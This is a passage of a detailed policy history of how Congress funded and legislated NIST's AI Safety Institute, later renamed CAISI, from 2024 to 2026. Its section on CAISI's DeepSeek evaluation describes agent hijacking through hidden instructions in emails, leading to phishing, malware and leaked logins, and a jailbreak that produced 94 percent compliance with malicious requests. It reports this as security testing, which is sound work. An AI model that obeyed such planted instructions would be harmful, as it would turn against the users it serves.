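The House and Senate appropriations committees responded to the request within two weeks of each other in July 2024, and they disagreed.

The Republican-led House Appropriations Committee published its report, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2025* (2024), on July 11. It recommended $1,415 million for NIST, $45 million below the fiscal 2024 level. The report noted that the research account would receive $28 million more than the administration had requested, but the account now included $245.7 million for outside projects. Without them, NIST's own research would have received about $757 million, a cut of nearly $100 million, or 11.7 percent, and $218 million less than the request.

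The House committee did not mention the institute in its pages on NIST. It supported AI research and measurement "within NIST's core mission objectives as authorized" in three sections of the CHIPS and Science Act and the defense act that contained the 2020 AI initiative. Elsewhere it recommended "up to the request" for research in critical and emerging technologies, without saying whether this included the AI increase. NIST could have decided that it did, but with a research budget $100 million smaller it would have had little to spend.

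The Democratic-led Senate committee approved its bill on July 25 with support from both parties. Its Senate Report 118-198 allowed NIST up to the requested amount for AI research, standards, testing and the institute, according to CRA's *FY25 Appropriations Update*. CRA also said the committee highly praised the creation of the institute and how NIST had asked the public for advice. MeriTalk reported that the bill "fully funds" the request for the institute, as did Robusto. This slightly overstated the funding, because the committee had again set a maximum.

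| Millions of dollars | Fiscal 2024 law | Fiscal 2025 request | House committee | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of NIST | 1,460.0 | 1,498.5 | 1,415.0 | About 1,530 |
| Research account | 1,080.0 | 975.0 | 1,003.0 | About 1,060 |
| Local projects in that account | 222.8 | 0 | 245.7 | About 90 |
| NIST's own research | 857.2 | 975.0 | 757.3 | About 970 |
| The institute | Up to $10 million | Part of a $47.7 million increase | No mention in the NIST section | Up to the request |

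The last two Senate figures for the research account are derived from CRA's report that the account would grow by more than 13 percent, excluding local projects. The Senate's "up to" wording would have hurt other programs less than the version in the fiscal 2024 law, because the account would have grown. NIST could have spent the full AI increase and still had about $65 million more for its other research than in fiscal 2024.

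### A small award and a year without a budget

While the committees were working, the institute received some money from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading agencies' computer systems. On July 23, 2024, the fund announced awards to the Commerce and Energy departments. *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response* (Nihill and Alder, 2024) gives the two departments' total as $13.8 million, so the institute received less than that. An award from this fund pays for a specific project, so it could not replace an annual budget for salaries.

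Congress never passed a regular spending bill for NIST for fiscal 2025. The year began on October 1, 2024, under a stopgap law. A continuing resolution that became law on March 15, 2025, extended the fiscal 2024 arrangement, including the $10 million limit for the institute, through September 30, 2025 (Public Knowledge, 2025, footnote). Neither the Senate committee's support for the AI request nor the House committee's cut to NIST's research took effect. Trump had already revoked the order on which the request was based.

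The coalition was much smaller by the time of that letter in May 2025. Public Knowledge, a technology policy group, and 23 other organizations asked House appropriators for the same $47.7 million for fiscal 2026. The new administration had not requested the money, so the groups had to cite Biden's request from the previous year. Anthropic had joined the coalition, but OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the letter.

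### Whether appropriators doubted the danger

The House Appropriations Committee did not object that the harms were only anticipated, either in its stated grounds for its cuts or in its pages on NIST. CRA's account of the Senate committee's report contains no such objection either, though it is a common explanation for the small sums. The closest statement is the House Science Committee's warning against standards based on speculation, but the signers of that warning did not control the money, and half of them asked for more funding.

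The fiscal 2024 round does not fit the explanation well. Supporters asked for $10 million, and the law allowed up to $10 million. Appropriators refused to provide the money on top of NIST's other funding, which was a real loss for NIST, but they did not reject a larger proposal. The senators who argued for the institute got the amount they wanted by citing only "potential" risks, before it had any test results.

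In fiscal 2025, the House committee neither funded nor named the institute, but it supported other AI work that depended on forecasts and covered much of the same subject. It praised NIST's work on AI and biotechnology and encouraged more evaluation, auditing and red-teaming for cybersecurity and biosecurity. It also wanted screening tools for synthetic DNA to guard against pathogens "capable of potentially causing a pandemic." The committee did not ask for proof that someone would use AI to cause a pandemic, though nobody had done so.

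Independent experts had inspected NIST's buildings and measured the damage, and the repair backlog exceeded $1 billion. Congress still cut maintenance funding by about one-third in fiscal 2024, from $130 million to $87.8 million. Better evidence of damage did not protect that budget, so it is also hard to be confident that stronger evidence about AI would have produced a much larger one for the institute.

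Doubts about the danger may still have played a part. An appropriator who thought the institute's case was speculative could have left the institute out, and the House committee gave no reason for its silence. But this explanation is an inference from the size of the budget, and the documents give more support to other explanations.

### Spending limits

The best-documented reason is the limit on total spending. In June 2023 Congress and Biden agreed to cap annual spending for fiscal 2024 and 2025 in the Fiscal Responsibility Act, which ended that year's dispute over the federal debt limit. The appropriations committees divide the capped total among their subcommittees, and each subcommittee then has to offset an increase for one agency with a cut to another. Ambrose (2024), in *Science Agencies Squeezed Under Budget Caps for FY24 and FY25*, blamed the caps for cuts at most science agencies.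 The House committee justified restraint by writing that Congress had to "reverse the unsustainable growth of the Federal Government."

In their July 2024 bills, the House and Senate appropriations committees responded to the same AI request, backed by the same arguments. The Senate committee accepted it in a bill that provided $5.2 billion more for commerce, justice and science than the fiscal 2024 level, according to the committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Fiscal Year 2025 Appropriations Bill* (2024). The House committee kept to tighter spending limits and did not accept the request. The comparison is imperfect because different parties controlled the two committees, but it is more consistent with the request failing in the House for lack of money than for lack of evidence.

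The caps explain why new programs had to compete for money, but not why the institute lost that competition. An additional $10 million would have been about 0.0013 percent of the $772.7 billion for non-defense programs, and Congress still increased funding for programs it wanted to protect. The Energy Department's Office of Science, for example, received 1.7 percent more in fiscal 2024, according to APS.

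### Local projects

Projects that members of Congress added to NIST's accounts received far more money than the institute. In fiscal 2024, the research account included $222.8 million for these projects, 22 times the most the institute could receive. Senators alone had directed $218 million to projects across NIST's accounts, according to Axios' *Congress stuffs NIST's budget with hundreds of millions in earmarks* (2024). Funding for projects in the research account rose by $160 million, while funding for NIST's own research fell by $33 million.

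NIST's full budget makes it less certain that the projects took the agency's money. NIST's construction account also funded local projects, and that funding fell from $332.3 million to $80.2 million. Across the two accounts, money for projects fell by about $92 million in fiscal 2024. Much of the apparent surge in the research account may therefore have been a shift from one kind of project to another. And if members had dropped all the projects, the subcommittee could have given the savings to prisons, weather satellites or any other program in the same bill.

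The claim is stronger for the House bill for fiscal 2025. The committee increased the research projects by $23 million while cutting NIST's own research by $100 million, so it plainly preferred the projects. It did not say whether it would have spent more on AI without the projects.

### The missing law and Biden's order

The institute also had no law of its own. The House committee's wording gives this explanation some support, because the committee endorsed AI work "as authorized" and cited three sections of law, none of which created the institute. The committee may have chosen this wording to avoid paying for an office Congress had not approved. But it may also have been listing NIST's legal authority as a matter of routine, and it did not criticize the institute for lacking a statute.

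Other appropriators were willing to fund the institute without an authorization. Congress allowed money for it in fiscal 2024, and the Senate committee would have allowed much more in fiscal 2025. Even an authorization would not have guaranteed full funding. The CHIPS and Science Act authorized $1.65 billion for NIST in fiscal 2024, but Congress appropriated $1.46 billion. APS calculated that NIST, the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department's Office of Science together received more than $8 billion less than the act's targets for that year.

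Partisan dislike of Biden's order is plausible but harder to document. In Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*, Dean Ball, who criticized the order's compute threshold, described many Republicans as put off by "the AI safety movement," which he thought they associated with progressive causes and censorship by technology companies. Ball also said many Republicans liked NIST, and he expected serious work on major AI risks to be easier under a Republican administration.

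The House committee openly objected to other Biden policies at NIST. It named the agency's climate center, greenhouse gas measurements and diversity program as work it would not support. It also barred NIST from spending money to complete guidance on when the government could override patents from federally funded research. It did not include the institute or the AI order among these objections. Republicans had also helped lead the requests for the institute's first $10 million in both chambers. Partisan feeling may explain why the House committee left the institute out of its report, but if its members wanted to close the institute, they could easily have said so there.

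## Bills to write the institute into law

While appropriators considered the fiscal 2025 request, the committees that write NIST's statutes worked on a law for the institute. The Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill in July 2024, and the House Science Committee approved a different one in September. Neither bill reached a vote of the full Senate or House, and both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. House Science approved a successor in June 2026, but the office still had no law of its own that December.

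### What a statute would have changed

The most urgent reason for a law in 2024 was the coming election. A new president could revoke Biden's order, and the Republican Party adopted a platform that July promising to do so. MeriTalk reported some doubt that the institute would last beyond the year unless Congress authorized it. If a law had established the institute, a president who disliked it could have neglected it or requested no money for it, but could not have lawfully abolished it without Congress.

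A law would also have given the institute lasting duties in place of the order's one-time tasks. Congress could require work every year and regular reports to the committees that oversee NIST.

NIST had to compete with AI companies for staff. It had a special power to hire a few technical experts outside the normal federal process, but that power was due to expire in 2027, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024). Both bills would have extended it.

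A statute could also specify an amount of funding. Appropriators learn from this amount how much the committee in charge of a program thinks the program needs, but they may hesitate to exceed it. A low figure could therefore have hurt the institute.

### The Senate bill

Maria Cantwell, the Democratic chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced S. 4178, the Future of AI Innovation Act, on April 18, 2024, with Democrat John Hickenlooper and Republicans Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn. The committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper, Blackburn Introduce Bill* presented it as a way to maintain American leadership in AI.

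The committee worked from a substitute text by Cantwell and Young, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024). The text kept the institute's name and gave NIST's director 90 days to establish it in law. The institute's mission would be to help companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices" for assessing AI systems. The institute would use only public information or information that companies volunteered.

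The listed duties were mostly about tools. The institute would support red-teaming, develop ways to detect AI-generated content, and help developers protect their models from data poisoning, which is tampering with training data. It would also catalog the tests that industry and universities already used and check whether they worked. That last duty was close to what the House Science leaders had wanted in their 2023 letter, where they complained about evaluations that lacked validity.

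A separate section of Cantwell and Young's bill would have the Commerce and Energy departments jointly run a program to test models for the gravest dangers. The departments would give priority to models' ability to carry out cyberattacks on their own and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They would also consider whether their tests suited models trained mainly on biological data, which could help someone create a pandemic. Biden's order had listed the same abilities, but the bill left out its compute threshold. Testing would be voluntary for developers. The departments could not disclose a company's confidential information, and the institute would gain no enforcement power.

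The testing program was therefore based on anticipated harm, and the institute's own duties were based on measurement. The sponsors' public reasons were almost entirely about competitiveness. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*, Young called the bill "critical to maintaining American leadership in the global race to advance AI." Blackburn mentioned new materials from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in her home state of Tennessee, and the use of AI to detect fentanyl. None of the five senators quoted there named any damage an AI model had done.

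The bill authorized no money for the institute, according to the *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The table also says the bill would let NIST hire up to 30 experts under the special power until 2035. The nonprofit considered even that number "extremely restrictive."

### Ted Cruz's objections

The committee had postponed its session on the bill several times. Ted Cruz, its senior Republican, filed dozens of amendments, including one to replace the bill's text, according to Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024).

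When the committee met on July 31, Cruz described the institute as the product of a scheme in which large companies exaggerate the dangers of their products, place former employees in government to write the rules, and then applaud the new bureaucracy. He said smaller competitors lose and innovation moves to China as a result. He called this *regulatory capture*, meaning that an industry gains control of the government's rules for it. His opening statement appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*.

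Ted Cruz also raised an objection that the appropriators never put in writing: "These existential dangers are all theoretical." He added that nobody had seen such damage from AI. He wanted laws aimed at harms people had already suffered, such as the Take It Down Act, which he had written with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. That act, which Trump signed in May 2025, covers explicit images published without consent, including AI fakes. It addressed harms with identifiable victims, which the institute's supporters could not point to. But it also created no new office for appropriators to fund, so its success is only loose evidence about what kind of proof Congress requires.

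Cruz's standard was less strict than it sounded, because he accepted that the government could guard against some risks immediately. His first example was cybersecurity vulnerabilities, and Cantwell and Young had put autonomous hacking at the top of their list of abilities to test.

Cruz's second complaint was that voluntary standards would lead to regulation. He said Biden had given NIST the job of guiding the standards by which other agencies would regulate AI, and that the bill would make permanent "a radical AI Safety Institute run by White House political officials" and technology companies, MeriTalk reported. The text gave the institute no power to regulate anyone, but his concern had some basis. Biden's reporting rules relied on NIST's red-teaming guidance, and the White House had said the institute would develop guidance for regulators. A clause to stop agencies from turning the institute's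 guidance into rules could have answered him, but Cantwell and Young's substitute had none.

Cruz objected more narrowly to the institute's ideology, attacking NIST's guide to generative AI for treating misinformation, environmental damage and "systemic biases" as risks. The committee adopted his amendment requiring the president to bar agencies from promoting a list of ideas, including that AI should be "designed in an equitable way," as quoted in Transformer's *Senate Commerce Committee advances*. It also adopted his limits on temporary fellows and contractors, which barred them from inherently governmental work and required annual audits. Another amendment it adopted, from Republican Ted Budd, would exclude China from the bill's international alliances until it met its trade commitments.

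With those changes, the committee approved the bill by voice vote (Senate Commerce Committee, *Executive Session*, 2024). In a recorded vote the same day, it approved a bill to give researchers access to computing power, 19 to 7. The lack of a recorded vote on the institute bill suggests that Cruz did not expect to defeat it or did not think it worth trying.

In November 2024, after the election, Cruz wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland to ask whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, the British research group where Heim and Koessler worked, should have registered as a foreign agent. In the letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he said the group had lobbied in Washington, belonged to the institute's consortium, and seemed to have helped shape NIST's draft guidance on the misuse of AI models, which cited the group several times. He expected that guidance to act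 as a "regulatory framework."

Citations and membership in a consortium of more than 200 organizations are weak evidence of control. Cruz also called the UK AI Safety Institute a regulator, though it had no regulatory powers. His better point was about accountability. The administration had agreed in April to align its AI testing methods with Britain's, and Cruz objected that Congress had never explicitly told it to cooperate in this way. S. 4178 would have done so by directing the institute to coordinate with its foreign counterparts, so his complaint was partly an argument for a statute, though not for that bill.

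### The House bill

Jay Obernolte introduced H.R. 9497 on September 9, 2024, with Democrat Ted Lieu and the two leaders of the House Science Committee, Frank Lucas and Zoe Lofgren. Obernolte, Lucas and Lofgren had all signed the 2023 letter, and parts of the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024) closely match its complaints. The letter had criticized the lack of agreed definitions, and the bill listed research on "common definitions" of AI safety among the new office's activities. It also required NIST to apply federal scientific integrity policies, with a confidential channel for staff, outside researchers or the public to report violations.

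The House bill's sponsors called the office the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. It would conduct evaluations, do research on measurement and advise other agencies. The bill would require NIST to support research on risks "across several timescales," including "demonstrable safety risks," and to assess how AI could threaten economic or national security. It named no weapon or type of attack. CAISI later described its focus as "demonstrable risks," but the House bill's research program also covered distant ones.

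The case for the bill was mainly about measurement. Obernolte told the committee on September 11 that the United States had to lead in setting standards for testing AI, and stressed that the center's standards would be voluntary and based on consensus. Lofgren made the broadest case, saying that AI was already creating "hazards on the roads" and that the science of AI safety was "in its infancy." Her remark about the roads was one of the few claims of observed harm in the debate over either bill. According to the transcript in *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* (Hendrix, 2024), no member spoke against the bill.

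The members disagreed about money. The bill authorized $10 million for fiscal 2025 and nothing after that, although Lucas described it as $10 million per year. Haley Stevens, another signer of the 2023 letter, offered an amendment to remove the figure. She said Britain had put more than $100 million into its institute and Canada had pledged $50 million. Lucas replied that $10 million was "more than enough" for now and that removing the figure would be a "blank check." Stevens withdrew the amendment, as she had told the committee's leaders she would.

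Lucas gave two reasons for the $10 million figure. It matched the institute's fiscal 2024 appropriation, and it was double the $5 million that he said NIST had spent that year on all its AI work. He gave no source for the $5 million. If that number was right, NIST had used at most half of what Congress allowed for the institute alone. His first reason was circular, because it based the authorization on the last appropriation rather than on what the institute needed. The figure would also have undercut the Senate Appropriations Committee, which had just agreed to allow NIST up to its full AI request.

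Lofgren also objected to the new name, which she thought would cause confusion at home and abroad. The committee added labor organizations to the groups that would work with the center, added privacy to its areas of focus, and approved the bill by voice vote.

| | Senate bill, S. 4178 | House bill, H.R. 9497 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the office | Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability |
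| Money authorized for it | No figure | $10 million for fiscal 2025 |
| Special hiring power | Up to 30 experts, until 2035 | Up to 15 experts, until 2029 |
| Risks named | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; infrastructure | "Demonstrable safety risks"; economic and national security |
| Company participation | Voluntary and confidential | Voluntary; agencies could not use the information to regulate the company |
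| Expiry | Testing program after seven years | Whole center after six years |
| Committee approval | Voice vote, July 31, 2024 | Voice vote, September 11, 2024 |

The House bill gave companies the strongest protection by barring federal, state, local and tribal agencies from regulating a company using information it had given NIST for the center's work. This partly addressed Cruz's worry about regulation and would probably have encouraged companies to share more. The Future of Life Institute called the provision "highly risky," because officials might learn of an urgent danger from a test and be unable to act on it. Regulators could still have acted on evidence from other sources, but there might have been none for an unreleased model.

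### The joint appeal of October 2024

Six weeks after the House committee's vote, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) organized a letter from 66 signers to the leaders of both chambers. OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, which had backed the April campaign for NIST's budget, signed it, and this time Anthropic, Google and Meta joined them. Lockheed Martin, the open-source AI developers EleutherAI and Hugging Face, and several groups that campaign on AI safety also signed. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had signed in April, did not.

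ITI and ARI (2024) asked Congress to write the institute into law before the end of the year. They wrote that other countries were setting up their own institutes and that without a law the United States would "risk letting other countries write the rules." They also said a statute would give NIST "much needed certainty." They mentioned national security and responsible development, but cited no incident, test result or forecast of harm. They asked for "necessary resources" but named no amount, which let them support both bills without taking a side on the $10 million.

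*Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), quotes the groups' leaders. Jason Oxman, ITI's president, warned that the country could fall behind in a "global AI race" and wanted Congress to authorize the institute permanently, though the House bill would have closed it after six years. Brad Carson, ARI's president, called a law "an easy, bipartisan step."

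Cruz saw support from the largest AI companies as a symptom of the problem. He had a point about their motives, since a government test could reassure customers and might make stricter rules seem less necessary. But regulatory capture usually works by imposing costs that only large firms can bear, and neither bill imposed any. The more likely danger was that companies would gain too much influence over the content of the tests. An amendment Young added to S. 4178 increased that danger by creating a foundation that could accept private donations to support NIST's work.

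### How the 2024 bills died

The law firm Mintz's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024) predicted in August that the bills were unlikely to pass because the Senate had little time left in an election year. Their best chance was for leaders to attach them to must-pass legislation in December. S. 4178 failed even though Chuck Schumer, who controlled the Senate's schedule as majority leader, was a sponsor.

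On December 18, 2024, Cantwell formally reported the bill to the full Senate without the written report that usually explains a committee's reasoning. Its placement on the Senate's calendar is the last action listed in The Lobby News' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*. The same day, the Congressional Budget Office sent the House Science Committee its cost estimate for H.R. 9497. The House had taken no action on that bill since September, according to AIP's *AI Advancement and Reliability Act*. Both bills expired when Congress adjourned a little over two weeks later.

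No congressional leader published a reason. Lack of time is the simplest explanation, and the two committees also had to settle differences over the name, funding, expiry date and protections for companies. Republicans were about to take control of the Senate, with Cruz as chairman of the Commerce Committee, so it is reasonable to infer that they had little incentive to hurry through a law preserving a Biden initiative. Only Cruz's opposition is documented as resting partly on doubts about the evidence, and his committee had approved the bill despite it.

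### New versions in 2026

Young and Cantwell reintroduced their bill on February 26, 2026, as the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026). Young, now in the majority, was the lead sponsor. The bill authorized CAISI, and Sen. Todd Young's office said it reflected Trump's AI Action Plan and the institute's "pro-innovation rebranding." The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill* still used the old name, "NIST AI Safety Institute," in a heading about the authorization, above a description of CAISI. The sponsors still argued mainly that foreign competitors were investing heavily in AI. In the House, the U.S. Congress' *American Leadership in AI Act*, a much broader bill, included a part on CAISI.

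Obernolte introduced H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), on June 18. His Democratic cosponsor was Valerie Foushee, who had also signed the 2023 letter. The 2024 bill's official title referred to leadership in evaluating the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems, but the 2026 title omitted those three words. Under the 2026 bill, the office would become the Center for AI Security and Innovation and keep the initials CAISI.

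The work had changed less than the title. The center would run voluntary, confidential tests of the most advanced models and study weaknesses such as data leaks and *model extraction* (copying a model by studying its answers). The protections against disclosure and regulatory use remained, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *AI Security and Innovation Act*.

The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25. The bill authorized $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032, or $120 million in all. Obernolte, its sponsor, called this "insufficient" for the center's responsibilities. He offered and then withdrew two amendments, one to raise the amount to $100 million a year and one to remove the cap on technical experts. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, said he favored a higher figure but wanted to authorize the center "in a manner that does not undermine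 future progress on the bill," Roll Call reported.

Babin gave a rare documented reason for a low funding figure. He feared a larger sum would make the bill harder to pass, though he did not say whose votes he was worried about. He did not question the danger or the center's competence.

### What changed for Obernolte

Obernolte never opposed the institute, though in December 2023 he questioned the research it might rely on. Ten weeks later he helped lead the request for its first $10 million. His estimate of the cost later rose. His 2024 bill authorized $10 million for a single year, and when Stevens and Lofgren said that was too little, he left Lucas to defend it. By 2026 he wanted $100 million a year.

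He justified the increase by the amount of work, not by a new harm or an alarming test result. He admitted that nobody could yet say "exactly how much money is required" and expected a better figure when the bill was ready for the House floor. This is consistent with the 2023 letter, in which he and his colleagues asked NIST not to get ahead of the science. He continued to support voluntary testing. In the same session, the committee approved a separate bill for a voluntary NIST program to track AI flaws and vulnerabilities, which could eventually supply some of the missing evidence.

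Obernolte moved further on regulation in early June 2026, when he and Democrat Lori Trahan released a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026). The draft would write CAISI into law, and it also covered the governance of frontier models, cybersecurity and AI's effects on workers. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reported that the draft would also override state AI laws for three years and give the federal government regulatory control over various aspects of AI. Obernolte may have accepted federal rules in exchange for a single national policy, since companies that dislike following many state laws have long wanted one. H.R. 9363, the smaller bill, would also write CAISI into law, so Congress could do that without passing the rest of the framework.

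In August, two months after the vote, PolicyRisk's tracker still listed the bill as in committee, and it had not passed by December. The Obernolte–Trahan framework remained a proposal.

By then other members of Congress wanted an office with much more power. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compared three proposals as they stood on December 4. Each would create a frontier AI regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models caused unintended harm to others. None would override stronger state laws, and none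 had become law.

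## New reasons, the same $10 million, 2025–2026

On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which the institute's officials had relied on when they asked for money. The institute continued under new instructions. Over the next two years, its testers produced the kind of measurements that Biden's officials had only promised, and AI agents did damage that governments could document. Congress set the same limit on the office's funding, $10 million, for each of fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026.

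The period is therefore a test of whether weak evidence kept the budget small. If it did, better evidence should have brought more money. The test is rough because the president, the Senate majority and the office's purpose also changed.

### What changed in June 2025

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the first name change, on June 3, 2025, as a correction. He complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that the new center would evaluate American AI systems and help improve them. He gave no examples of either. AISI had no regulatory power, so it is unclear which regulations he meant.

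The Commerce Department published a list of duties with the announcement. NIST still uses nearly the same list on the center's page, with "SI" in place of "AI." The table compares these duties with the work Biden's officials had given the institute.

| Work | AISI, to June 2025 | CAISI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreements with developers | Yes | Yes |
| Unclassified tests of hacking, biological and chemical risks | Yes | Yes, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" |
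| Tests of a model's ability to act on its own | Yes | Not listed |
| Discrimination and threats to individuals | "As appropriate" | Not listed |
| Standards for authenticating AI-generated content | Yes | Not listed |
| Assessing foreign models, their spread and their security flaws | Not listed | Yes |
| Relations with other governments | Align testing methods with Britain's | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation |

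CAISI was still the companies' main point of contact in the government, and it still tested models for the dangers that Biden had listed in his 2024 memorandum. The department dropped the harms to individuals that Harris had described in London, which the institute had never tested for. It also left out autonomy, which is more surprising given what AI agents did a year later. CAISI could have tested for autonomy anyway, because the words "such as" came before the list of risks, but no one had told it to.

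The new duties were mostly about rivals. CAISI was to assess the abilities of American and "adversary" systems, how widely people were adopting foreign ones, and whether those systems contained *backdoors*, hidden ways for an outsider to take control. The institute's supporters in Congress had argued since January 2024 that it would help keep the United States ahead, but they hadn't said how anyone would check, and the new duties made checking part of the institute's job.

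Trump's AI Action Plan, published that July, also assigned CAISI to evaluate advanced models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers, and to study whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points. Officials were to publish the studies of Chinese models "as appropriate." The plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity programs and climate change from its Risk Management Framework, a change that would address part of Cruz's 2024 complaint.

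### The DeepSeek evaluation

On September 30, 2025, CAISI published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. CAISI ran the models through 19 benchmarks, some public and others it had built with universities and federal agencies.

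The best American model did better than the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks. Despite DeepSeek's reputation for low prices, one American model cost 35 percent less on average to reach a similar level of performance.

CAISI also tested the models' security against *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as an email, to turn the agent against its user. Agents built on R1-0528, which CAISI judged the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528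 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

This result measures capability more clearly than the institute's 2024 tests did, because the difference between 94 and 8 is obvious without a margin of error. A company choosing a model could act on it the same day.

The 8 percent figure needs more caution because it applies to one known technique, and a determined attacker would try many. CAISI also staged the attacks itself, so it did not show that DeepSeek's weaknesses had harmed anyone.

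The evaluation was in one respect an awkward argument for a larger budget. The officials who defended the institute in 2023 had feared very capable models, but CAISI reported that a foreign model was less capable than its American rivals and easier to trick. Lutnick concluded that "American AI dominates." An appropriator who agreed with him would have found the center useful but seen no urgent need to enlarge it.

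CAISI kept publishing such comparisons, including an evaluation of a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on May 1, 2026. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, later cited that evaluation in a letter as an example of CAISI's value.

### The fiscal 2026 law

In its first budget request, for fiscal 2026, the administration proposed cutting NIST's funding by $325 million, or about 28 percent, from the previous year, rather than treating the agency as useful for competing with China. According to MeriTalk, it justified the cut by claiming that NIST had paid for curricula that promoted "a radical climate agenda," a reason unrelated to AI. About $125 million of the cut would have come from research, including work on cybersecurity and privacy.

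A House appropriations subcommittee rejected the cut and proposed $1.28 billion, nearly $123 million more than NIST had. But it set aside nearly $273 million for members' local projects. If that money came out of the $980 million research account, as it had in the House committee's bill the year before, NIST's own research would have received about $707 million, or $150 million less than in fiscal 2025.

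The bill then remained pending through a record government shutdown. Negotiators published a final text on January 5, 2026, the House passed it by 397 to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15, and Trump signed it on January 23. It gave NIST $1,847.1 million, more than twice what the administration had wanted. Besides the $55 million minimum for NIST's AI work, the negotiators allowed CAISI up to $10 million to "expand on" the agency's efforts, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. Although this money was meant for expansion, the office's maximum had been $10 million since March 2024.

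| Millions of dollars | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of NIST | 1,460.0 | 1,157 | 1,847.1 |
| Research account | 1,080.0 | 857 | 1,249.2 |
| Maximum for the office | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Maximum as a share of the research account | 0.9% | 1.2% | 0.8% |

The fiscal 2025 figures are lower mainly because that year's stopgap law left out local projects. Their return in 2026 accounts for part of the later rise.

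Even so, these figures weaken the best-documented explanation for the earlier rounds. The Fiscal Responsibility Act's caps applied to 2024 and 2025. Money was still tight in 2026, when the bill for commerce, justice and science grew by only 0.2 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). But NIST did far better. Its research account grew by $392 million, and doubling the center's maximum would have taken 2.6 percent of that increase.

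Doubts about AI in general do not explain the figure either, because the negotiators guaranteed money for NIST's other AI work. They may have preferred the agency's established laboratories to a new office without a statute. They may also have copied the figure from the last regular spending law, as happens with many small budget items. Both explanations are inferences, because the passage on CAISI states what the money is for but doesn't explain the amount.

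The negotiators also made it harder for NIST to find more money on its own. They told agencies to follow the explanatory statement and barred them from cutting the programs it listed, or moving money between them, without the appropriations committees' consent. NIST had launched the institute in 2024 by reprogramming funds with Congress's permission, and would have needed permission again to move more.

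Susan Collins, who chaired the Senate committee, praised the bill for strengthening American competitiveness and protecting sensitive technologies. Tom Cole, her House counterpart, listed AI among the investments that would help the country counter Chinese spending on research. In the passages that Federal Budget IQ quoted, neither mentioned a danger from the models themselves.

### Executive Order 14409

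By the spring of 2026, the security agencies were dealing with advanced AI models' hacking abilities. On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models.

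The NSA's director would use that process to decide which models were "covered frontier models." Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Trump ruled out interpreting the section as a licensing requirement.

The commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director, appears in the section only as one of the officials the three lead agencies must consult. Trump did not name CAISI anywhere in the order, although it had been testing models for hacking ability since 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute.

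Trump's threshold improved on Biden's in one respect, because it used tests of what a model could do rather than training compute. But the tests are secret, so outside experts cannot check them, just as they could not check the corporate research that the House Science leaders criticized in 2023.

There were good reasons to give the work to the NSA. Kelly's 2024 argument about the security agencies' expertise is also a reason to let them run the tests. In addition, a public list of the attacks a model can carry out would help attackers.

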